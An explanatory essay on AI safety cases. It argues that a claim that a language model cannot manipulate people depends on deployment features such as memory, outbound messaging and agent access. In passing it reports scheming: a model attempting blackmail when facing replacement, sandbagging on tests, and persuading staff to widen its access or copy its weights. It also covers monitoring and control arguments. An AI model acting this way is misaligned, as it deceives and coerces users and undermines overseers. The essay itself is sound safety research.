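# How Claims That an AI Model Cannot Manipulate People Depend on Its Deployment

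## What it means to claim that a model cannot manipulate people

Companies that build large language models test them before release for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as manipulating people or helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a model scores low on the manipulation tests, its developer may make an inability claim, arguing that the model is safe because it could not manipulate people even if it or its user tried. It can be hard to tell whether the claim covers the trained model alone or the model together with the product around it.

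For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the company's alert threshold for harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind such results, in which people talked with the model in a chat window for at least five exchanges. Two months after the safety report, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, photos and other Google apps. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that the feature finds relevant pieces of the user's emails, photos and past chats and places them in the model's working context. Google has also built products that act before the user asks. *Help boost your daily productivity with CC, a new experimental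 AI agent* (Google, 2025) presents an assistant that emails its users a briefing every morning. Users can also ask it to remember things. A later feature, Daily Brief, composes a similar summary from email, calendar and earlier Gemini chats, according to Google.

Google says Personal Intelligence uses the Gemini 3 series but doesn't give the exact version, so the product's weights may differ from those tested. If the weights are identical, does the test result still hold for the product?

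Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. The deployment configuration is everything around the weights that determines what the model can remember, whom it can reach and what it can do. In the hypothetical case, the weights stay fixed and the configuration changes. The measurements still hold for the people and chat window tested, but it is doubtful that they support the same conclusion about a product that knows its user and starts conversations. Safety engineers have a format for writing out this kind of inference.

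### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and the format has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. The paper quotes a definition from safety engineering that refers to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". Under that definition, anyone writing a safety case for a set of weights must state where the weights will run.

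A common notation splits the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For manipulation, the claim might be that a model in a certain chat app cannot shift its users' beliefs enough to cause severe harm. The evidence would be the results of a study with human participants. The argument would have to hold that the study resembled the app, that its participants were about as easy to sway as real users, that the testers got the model to manipulate as well as it can, and that the measured shift in beliefs is a fair proxy for the harm. Adding memory to the app would not change the study's results, but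 it would undermine the premise that the study resembled the app.

Developers can easily leave out this middle step. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for cyberattack risk because one of its claims rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The omission matters because assumptions about deployment belong in that argument.

Their larger complaint is that AI developers tend to write their safety cases at release, on the ground that tests found nothing dangerous, whereas older industries maintain the document from early design until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. This is hard to imitate with language models because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. An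 inability claim therefore depends far more on testing than the safety case for an engine does, and it weakens more when the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that a model will not cause some harm, and illustrates three of them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). The fourth argument, deference, is for systems too advanced for people to judge, and relies on credible AI advisers to vouch for the system's safety.

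An inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to manipulate people. A control argument is that even if the model has the skill, safeguards would stop the harm, for instance a monitor that flags manipulative messages before anyone acts on them. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not try to manipulate people even if it had the skill and the opportunity. Evidence for one of these arguments can be nearly useless for another. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. This counts against a trustworthiness argument but shows little about ability, because an attempt in a simulation does not show that a real engineer would have given in.

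Developers often rely on inability without using the word. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this reasoning policy by counting a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. Clymer and colleagues reserve the term "inability" for systems that could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, a much stricter standard than failing a test in one setting.

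### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, rather than by giving them good reasons. Suppose an assistant steers a user towards a savings fund. If it convinces her by setting out the fund's fees and record, it has used rational persuasion. If it keeps returning to her fear of a poor old age until she stops comparing funds, it has manipulated her. Misstating the fees would be deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. Threatening to show her private messages to her employer would be coercion, which they place outside manipulation because it forcibly narrows a person's options, and someone who gives in to a threat may be reasoning well.

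Other researchers define manipulation differently. Dassanayake and colleagues divide it into incentivisation, persuasion and deception, and so count bribery and blackmail as manipulation. They also include arguments that appeal to apparently valid reasons, when a model uses them to steer someone towards an outcome that harms that person or the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An earlier review, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), found that the possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that each is hard to define precisely.

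The disagreement matters because two developers could make the same inability claim and mean different things by it, so a usable claim has to name the kinds of influence it covers. For example, a study of persuasion in a chat window offers almost no evidence about blackmail, which depends less on eloquence than on access to private information, such as the victim's email.

Akbulut and colleagues measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking with the model, but such a change may come from good reasons, manipulative ones or both. If an adequate test finds that the model cannot change people's beliefs or behaviour at all, it cannot manipulate them either. When the model does have an effect, the developer must show that good reasons caused it or that it is too small to matter. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed a comparison without generative AI, so "cannot manipulate" here means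 only that Google DeepMind found an effect that fell short of a threshold.

### Misuse and misalignment

An inability claim also has to specify whose purposes the manipulation would serve. In misuse, a person uses the model to manipulate others, as when a fraudster uses it to win a victim's trust. In misalignment, the model manipulates people in pursuit of a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. Google DeepMind's framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as an exploratory one for misuse in direct interactions between people and AI. Dassanayake and colleagues study misalignment in a model used inside the company that developed it, where it might persuade an employee to widen its access or copy its weights to an outside server.

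Taking memory and messaging out of a product constrains a misaligned model much more than it constrains a determined fraudster who uses the model. A misaligned model has to work with the affordances it has (the actions its deployment makes possible, such as sending an email) or obtain more. A fraudster with only a chat window can keep his own notes on the victim, open his own accounts and paste the model's text into his own messages. The change still raises the fraudster's costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and a model that handles delivery itself removes part of that cost.

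Some harm fits neither description. The same report cites studies in which products that developers optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence without anyone planning it. A test in which researchers instruct the model to change someone's mind may miss such harm.

### Direct and indirect inability arguments

Dassanayake and colleagues describe in detail what an inability argument for manipulation would require. They consider only a misaligned model and the employees around it, but much of their reasoning also applies to products for the public.

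The direct form of the argument relies on tests of whole manipulation attempts. These tests need human participants because success depends on whether a person gives way. In the proposed design, a participant plays an employee who works with an AI assistant on an ordinary task, such as debugging code or drawing a conclusion from a large set of documents. The assistant also has a hidden side task that it can complete only if the participant takes one specific action, such as handing over a password or running a command that the assistant lacks the privileges to run. The action must carry realistic consequences or at least look suspicious, because otherwise the assistant could simply ask for it. Participants do not know about the side task, and the assistant's affordances should match those of the real deployment.

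A model's failure to manipulate people in a test is weak evidence that it cannot, unless the testers brought out its best performance. This is called elicitation, and it takes particular effort here because developers usually train models to refuse to manipulate. Testers can use a version trained only to follow instructions, train the model further to manipulate, or find prompts that get around its refusals. A misaligned model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can check for this by adding random noise to the model's weights. A model with limited ability should get steadily worse, while a sandbagging model often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the concealment before it damages the skill.

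As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task. This demanding standard requires about 4,600 trials per task if all trials are independent and the model fails every one (0.999^*n* ≤ 0.01, where *n* is the number of trials). By comparison, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants across nine studies, including control groups. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues knew of no test in which a frontier model pursued a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic setting.

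The indirect form avoids whole attempts and looks for a missing ingredient. If manipulation requires certain abilities and the model lacks them, an attempt should fail. The authors propose three:

- **Situational awareness** is the model's understanding of itself and its surroundings. Inside a company this includes who holds which privileges and where the weights are stored.
- **Strategic planning** covers forming a plan, adapting it after setbacks and pursuing it across separate conversations or copies of the model.
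- **Theory of mind** is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to predict what they will do as a result.

Tests for such abilities already exist, and they are much cheaper to run because most need no human participants. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, though Google DeepMind used that result to assess misalignment, not manipulation.

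The paper ranks the direct form higher because the indirect form also has to assume that the list of abilities covers every route to a successful attack. The list may have gaps, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly could still manipulate someone within a single short conversation. The ranking is sound for the deployment that the testers imitated. But a direct test is strong because it closely imitates one deployment, so a new product feature can quickly make its result less reliable.

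Ability scores can also go out of date, because tools, further training or software around the model (scaffolding) may raise its performance after release. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore want the pass marks for the indirect tests set conservatively, with a buffer for the improvements that developers expect during deployment. They do not say how large the buffer should be. Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating a similar margin by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more.

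Four product features are especially likely to use up such a buffer. Memory carries information about a person from one conversation into later ones. A persistent account gives the model, or whoever directs it, a lasting identity for interacting with the same people again. Outbound messaging lets the model contact someone who has not contacted it first. Agent access lets it act through tools and other software, for example to research a person or buy something. A model that plans poorly across conversations may need less skill if a stored record shows where it left off. Google's morning briefings combine such a record with unprompted messages, and a test confined to one chat does not measure the effect of either.

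## Why the same model can pass in one deployment and fail in another

A published safety case can leave unclear which parts of an AI system it covers. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Six outside reviewers examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found nothing to indicate whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and surrounding software.

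Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a specified context. One of their examples is the phishing email, which lures its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email looks like any other work email, and the model that writes it never sees the harmful part. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

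*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes between a model's absolute and contextual capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything the model could do given any set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. Adding affordances expands a model's contextual capabilities without changing its absolute ones.

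Unlike outbound messaging, which lets a model use a skill it already has, memory can change the skill itself. Many products implement memory as a retrieval database, from which software pulls text into the model's context. Sharkey and colleagues count this database as part of the system and warn that changing it may change even absolute capabilities, because models learn from what is in their context.

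### The argument from wider to narrower deployments

Let *S*(*w*, *c*) be the best success rate that weights *w* can reach in configuration *c*, using the most effective strategy available to the model or to whoever directs it. Success must be defined the same way for every configuration, such as getting a person to hand over a password within a month, and the people must come from the same population.

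1. Configuration *c*′ is wider than *c*, meaning that it has every feature of *c* and at least one more.
2. The model can ignore the extra features at no cost. If it leaves them unused, everything goes as it would have gone without them.
3. Every strategy that is available in *c* is therefore available in *c*′ and works equally well there.
4. The best strategy in *c*′ is at least as good as the best one in *c*, so *S*(*w*, *c*′) ≥ *S*(*w*, *c*).

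Suppose a developer will tolerate any success rate *S* below some threshold *t*. If *S* stays below *t* in the most permissive configuration, it stays below *t* in every narrower one. But a low *S* in a plain chat window does not limit how high *S* could be once the product has memory and can send messages.

This affects how much testing is needed. Memory, persistent accounts, outbound messaging and agent access can each be on or off, which gives sixteen configurations. If the premises hold, a sound result with all four on also covers the other fifteen, while a result with all four off covers only that configuration. Results don't carry over between two configurations if each has a feature the other lacks, such as one with memory but no messaging and one with messaging but no memory.

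Dassanayake and colleagues reason similarly about testing safeguards against manipulation. They suggest that the test environment could include affordances or channels of interaction that the real deployment lacks. Safeguards that work there should work at least as well in the real, narrower setting.

Because *S* is a maximum, a measured success rate is only a lower bound on it, sampling error aside, and an inability claim needs an upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limits of evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something but cannot conclusively show that it is unable.

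Elicitation is supposed to close this gap, but testers have to do it in the wide configuration. If they find a good strategy for the chat window, then switch on memory without working out how a manipulator would use it, their measured rate might stay flat or fall while the true *S* goes up. One quick check is to replay the best strategy from the narrow test in the wide configuration. If it does clearly worse there, some added feature is hindering it and the second premise is false.

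### Features that carry a cost

Deployments differ in whether they log use, and a persistent account leaves a record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that identifying malicious use after the fact is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because analysts can read together what may be hundreds of queries from one account. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter people from misuse. A manipulation campaign could do worse through a persistent account than through scattered anonymous chats if the operator reads the records and closes the account halfway through.

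Suspicion can have a similar effect. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that people who know they are taking part in a manipulation study become harder to persuade. Users of a product could also become harder to persuade if an unexpected message from an assistant, or a remark that reveals how much it remembers, makes them suspicious.

Then there is clutter. A model whose context fills up with old conversations may get worse at the task in front of it, and several benchmarks show this happening:

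- *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tested whether agents could find and resolve problems buried among irrelevant documents. With 50 such documents GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed comparably. With 100, GPT-5 scored 0.377, Opus 0.293 and Sonnet 0.256 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.
- In *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), the accuracy of an agent built on GPT-4o generally rose as its prompt included more stored memories, and then declined.
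- *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model with no external memory beat versions with added memory at most context lengths. The puzzles required every past constraint, and retrieval lost some of them.
- *TIDE* (2026) reports that keeping recent turns in working memory hurt several models in FrozenLake, an environment that mostly tests reasoning.

None of these tasks involves persuasion, and some of the models are old. But the results show that an added feature can lower performance, so the second premise should be checked.

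Whether the model can ignore a feature depends on how engineers build it. The model can choose not to call a memory tool, but if the product inserts retrieved memories into every prompt, the model has to work with them even when they aren't useful. Similarly, the model can skip a message if it decides when to write, but not if the product sends a briefing every morning.

When a feature might make manipulation harder, testers can run the assessment with it on and off and use the higher success rate. Logging needs slightly different treatment, because it hinders a manipulator only while somebody reads the logs and acts on them. The cautious choice is to test without that protection and argue for its benefit separately.

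### A campaign in four steps

All the numbers in this example and the next are invented to show how the features enter the calculation. They are not evidence about any real model.

Imagine a model that tries to talk someone into a bad investment. It has to learn what the person cares about (a chance of 0.6), win some trust in a first conversation (0.5), reach the person again before the trust fades (0.8) and finally get the person to pay (0.3). Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole campaign works is

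0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

If the model has no way to contact the person again, the chance of the third step drops to zero, and so does the overall chance, even though the weights are the same and the model is just as good at the other three steps. A test confined to one conversation could measure the first two steps accurately without measuring the third at all.

The effect of one feature can also depend on another. Suppose memory raises the last probability from 0.3 to 0.5, because the model can return to the exact worry the person mentioned before. The campaign then succeeds 12% of the time with both memory and a way to make contact, 7.2% of the time with contact alone, and never with memory alone. If the developer's threshold is 10%, the model passes with either feature alone but fails with both.

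The zero applies only to this campaign, though, and *S* is the highest rate over all campaigns. If the model could also get the payment within a single conversation 2% of the time, removing further contact would lower *S* from 7.2% to 2%. To claim that a missing feature makes manipulation impossible, a developer has to show that every campaign that could work needs that feature.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) multiply probabilities in the same way. They estimate risk as the chance that a system can scheme, times the chance that it will if it can, times the chance that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. They find this breakdown useful for organising the reasoning but expect that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated with current methods. That warning applies more strongly to multiplying four guesses about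 human behaviour.

### Small shifts that add up

The second example concerns opinion, where there may be no decisive step at all. Each contact shifts a person's opinion by *d* points on some scale, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next contact. Right after the first contact the shift is *d*. After the second it is *d* + *dr*, after the third *d* + *dr* + *dr*², and after *N* contacts

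*d*(1 − *r*^*N*) / (1 − *r*).

With *d* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *N* = 8, the shift is about 4.2 points. If the developer's limit is 3 points, the model passes a study with one conversation, which finds a shift of 1 point, but the shift would exceed the limit at the fifth conversation.

The three quantities affect the shift to different degrees. As contacts continue, the shift approaches a ceiling of *d*/(1 − *r*), which is 5 points here, so going from 8 contacts to 20 adds only about 0.8 points. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 with 8 contacts brings the shift to about 5.7 points and doubles the ceiling. Anything that makes each contact 50% more effective, so that *d* = 1.5, raises the shift after 8 contacts to about 6.2 points.

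Messaging can change two of these quantities at once. If the model writes twice as often over the same period, *N* rises to 16 and less of the effect fades between messages. If fading depends only on elapsed time, the new *r* is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89. The total shift is about 7.9 points, nearly double, if each message still has its full effect.

That proviso is doubtful, because people get tired of being lectured. Suppose each contact has only 90% of the effect of the one before it, with *r* back at 0.8. The shift then peaks at about 2.7 points after the sixth contact and never reaches the limit. From the seventh contact on, each one adds slightly less than has faded since the one before, so further contacts only slow the decline.

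The table shows where each feature would plausibly have its main effect. The size of these effects can only be measured by experiments on personalisation and on contact over weeks.

| Feature | In the four-step campaign | In the repeated-contact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Raises the first chance (knowing the person) and the last (choosing the right appeal) | Raises *d*, if messages that fit the person work better |
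| Persistent account | Raises the third chance, because the person recognises who is returning | Allows *N* to exceed 1 for the same relationship |
| Outbound messaging | Raises the third chance, because the model need not wait for the person | Raises *N*, and raises *r* by shortening the gaps |
| Agent access | Raises the first chance through research and the last by completing the action on the spot | May raise *d* by supplying fresh material |

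Neither calculation includes the number of people targeted. A success rate of 7.2% means about 72 successes among 1,000 targets, and agent access may make it much easier to approach 1,000 people without changing the rate. A threshold for *S* therefore has to come with an assumption about how many people the model will target.

### The dispute over inability and control

So far "inability" has meant a low *S* in some stated configuration. Clymer and colleagues would object to that usage, because their stricter standard requires the claim to hold even if anyone can download the weights and run them without safeguards. In the notation above, *S*(*w*, *c*) has to be low for every realistic *c*, including those that users assemble themselves, before the inability can be attributed to the weights.

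A claim that holds because the product lacks memory or messaging does not meet this standard. It looks much more like what Clymer and colleagues call isolation, which they classify as control. In an isolation argument, developers restrict a system to a few intended channels and then show that it cannot cause unacceptable outcomes through them. Dassanayake and colleagues likewise classify "memory sanitation", the removal of personal information from a model's context, as a control measure.

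The boundary is less clear in other cases. Balesni and colleagues define inability as being incapable of a task even when no human tries to prevent it. They also accept an inability argument when a model lacks an ability only in its target deployment setting, for instance because it is not allowed to write out intermediate reasoning there. A developer who leaves out memory because it is expensive to build is not trying to prevent anything. Under this definition, two products with the same weights, features and *S* could therefore need different arguments if one lacks memory because nobody built it and the other because the developer switched it off for safety.

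It seems better to choose the label by what has to stay true after release. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues require that the weights be secure, since a thief could run the model without its restrictions. Lee and colleagues' sample control argument assumes, among other things, that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities. A claim that relies on the model lacking memory needs both assurances, and a further one that the model will continue to lack memory. The objection is therefore right about the label, but it does not support a claim about the weights based on a chat-window test, because the strict standard requires evidence from the most permissive configuration or a very wide margin of safety.

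Some models meet the strict standard for some tasks. Balesni and colleagues observe that the design and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. If a model were hopeless at manipulation, *S* would be close to zero in every configuration, and Cullen would be right that safety can be a property of the model. As models improve, *S* depends more on the configuration, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits better. Clymer and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will work for more capable models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that other arguments will take over in the long run.

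Training a model to refuse does not establish the strict claim. Lee and colleagues illustrate an "intrinsic" argument with a system that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and they list safety training that enforces refusals as part of the support. But further training can remove refusals, so they are evidence of what a model tends to do and provide little evidence about *S*.

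If the claim is a control argument, it also matters who can make it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, with scheming as the risk. It concludes that such customers could use a safety case for the model as a component of their own control argument, but that developers do not currently make such safety cases available. A similar division of labour would suit manipulation. The developer is best placed to test the weights in a permissive configuration, while a business that connects the model to its customer messages knows what it has switched on.

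### What a human misuser can supply

For misuse, the relevant configuration is the product plus everything its user brings, because a fraudster can supply his own memory and messaging. In a product with no messaging, a misaligned model attempting the four-step campaign cannot get past the third step, so its chance of success is zero. A fraudster using the same product can send the messages from his own phone, which brings the chance back to 7.2%.

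Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people misusing a model can divide the work so that the model's part looks innocent. In a disinformation campaign, for example, the model might summarise news stories accurately while the person running the campaign adds the misleading context. A test that looks only at what the model writes, or that gives it no human partner, could miss most of the harm. To support a claim about misuse, the testers should include someone who plays the fraudster, with the ordinary tools a fraudster would have.

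The baseline for comparison also depends on the deployment. A fraudster with his own notes, accounts and phone had some chance of success before the model existed. If that chance was 5% (another invented number), the model has raised it by 2.2 percentage points, to 7.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing this marginal risk, meaning the increase over what people can already do with existing tools. When a misaligned model acts alone, there is no human baseline to subtract, so the whole 7.2% counts.

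Product features can still matter for misuse, because they may hold information that the fraudster could not supply from his own notes on the victim. For example, the victim's assistant may remember years of private conversations, which the fraudster could exploit if he gained influence over the assistant.

### Substitutes for missing features

Ordinary use can partly make up for a feature that a deployment lacks, without the model or anyone else planning it. A user can paste old chats into a new one, which partly replaces memory. If a user opens the app every evening, the model's ability to message them first matters less.

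A deployment can also make up for a model's limited skill. Google DeepMind's scheming case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two accidents as counter-examples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents involved access to a privileged channel and a failure of the usual checks, but no stealth. Similarly, a model may need less skill to manipulate people through a channel they already trust than a test in a neutral chat window would suggest.

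Sharkey and colleagues use the term "reachable capabilities" for what a system can do once it has obtained further affordances. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. They also imagine a very capable system that can interact with the world only by talking with researchers through a terminal, and that might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Balesni and colleagues raise the same concern about autonomous systems, which could gain affordances that nobody meant to give them.

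Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot manipulate people because it has no way to send messages. This argument is partly circular, because a user or an employee could give the model a way to send them, and persuading that person to do so would itself be manipulation. The claim therefore assumes that the model cannot talk anyone into widening its access, and the developer has to test that assumption separately while the model's access is still restricted.

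Most substitutes will be worse than the feature they replace, because people forget to paste in old chats or never come back. In the four-step campaign, if the model cannot contact the person but there is a 0.2 chance that the person returns unprompted while the trust lasts, the total risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8%. That is a quarter of the original risk, and 1.8%, rather than zero, is the figure to compare with the threshold.

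## Memory across conversations

A user can paste an old chat into a new one, and a memory feature does the same thing automatically. In both cases the model's weights stay the same, and the model can use information from the old chat only because the prompt contains some text about it.

### How old conversations reach the model

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide a memory system into three parts, which run in this order:

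1. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian". In many systems a language model writes them.
2. Retrieval picks the notes to use in a new conversation. Some systems take everything they hold, while others search for notes close in meaning to the user's new message.
3. Formatting puts the chosen notes into the prompt, often as a list above the user's question.

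*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest version of memory across conversations as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where the prompt *p* is the set of notes *M* followed by the new question *q*. The model reads both as one text. Without *M*, it would answer the user as it would a stranger.

Anthropic's assistant Claude has two kinds of memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes under separate topics during a chat. This is on by default for individual plans. On paid plans, Claude can also search the full text of past chats. An earlier version had only the search, and each chat began blank. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the model to list its tools, the list included two for searching past conversations.

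ChatGPT draws on more sources, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The newer version of memory continually updates a summary of the user. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, so it may have more personal information when answering one question than when answering another from the same person.

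### What a manipulator gains

Memory would help the assistant in the earlier example steer the user towards a savings fund. With a note that her mother ran out of money in retirement, it can play on her fear of the same happening to her. With a record of what it claimed about the fund in March, it can avoid contradicting itself in May. If she has agreed to look at the application form, it can start the next conversation there. If she ignored the charts but wrote three paragraphs when her mother came up, the old chat shows what works on her, and the model can use that without further training.

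Some agents can already store more general lessons. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, that can write reusable procedures as well as notes about the user.

Ordinary product memory is poorly suited to this, though. It is designed to save users from repeating themselves, and the extraction step may discard what a manipulator would want to keep. Users can also read much of what is stored. Claude lists its saved topics in the settings, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that the product can still use. A memory feature also does not guarantee that a model will stay consistent across conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether a model will go along with false memories that are not in its store.

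### Does knowing the person help?

Most of the experimental evidence concerns tailoring, and the two best-known results appear to conflict.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote short ads and political appeals, each aimed at one psychological trait. The prompts were as brief as a request for an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". People generally preferred the messages that matched their own traits. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching usually worked for extraversion but never for agreeableness.

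Their last study most resembles a product with memory. It used personality scores collected from participants six to nine months earlier, and compared an ad written for each person with a generic one. Among people rating their first ad for a weekend in Rome, the personal version scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness. It also raised the amount they said they would pay by $117. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

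In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with people in Britain about 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants. Giving the model personal information about the participant moved opinions by a further 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, about twenty times the effect of personalisation.

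Akbulut and colleagues put some of the conflict down to how each team defined and implemented personalisation. The designs differ in at least four ways:

| | Matz and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knew | One psychological trait | The person's opinion and written reasons; in later studies, also nine demographic and political facts |
| Form of the appeal | One fixed message | A live conversation of 2 to 10 turns |
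| Comparison | Usually a message aimed at a different trait or value; in the last study, a generic one | A conversation without the personal information |
| Outcome | Rated persuasiveness and willingness to pay | Opinion on the issue, from 0 to 100 |

Only the first row is about the definition in the narrow sense, and it explains little by itself. The study that gave the persuader people's written reasons for their views found a smaller effect than the one that gave it the word "extravert", even though the reasons would surely be more useful.

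The form of the appeal and the comparison probably matter more. In a live conversation, a model that starts with no file on the person may get much of the same information from their answers within a few turns. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the value of knowing the person in advance, which is less than the full value of adapting to them. By contrast, most of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues can make tailoring look stronger than it is. Extraverts may prefer the extraverted ad to the introverted one because the introverted one put them off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from the appeal of the matching ad.

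Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports that people rated real political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality, but this doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's mind. In a preregistered study where each person saw one iPhone ad and one political speech, matching raised persuasiveness ratings but had no significant effect on willingness to pay or donate. No experiment has varied all four factors together, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each one explains.

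Tailoring also depends on different people responding differently to the same message, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes as disputed. The best strategy in the British experiments, packing the conversation with facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. If that strategy works on nearly everyone, a profile of the user would add little.

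The 0.43 points measure what a short questionnaire added in a single conversation about politics, so they shouldn't be treated as a limit on what memory can do. Neither team gave a model a year of someone's chats about debts, quarrels and health scares, or tested whether a model could resume an earlier attempt.

### How stored notes change the model's answers

Researchers have tested richer memories mostly in work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. These studies show how far stored text can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. They don't measure manipulation, because in sycophancy the user's belief influences the model, the reverse of the savings-fund example. But a model that repeats a person's own mistake to her as advice may entrench it without giving her any good reason to believe it.

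For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

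With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36% of the time. A memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, while the raw chats raised them by only 12 and 2 points. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the raw chats. Unrelated chats about nobody in particular also raised Gemini's rate by 9 points, so some of the effect came from extra text of any kind.

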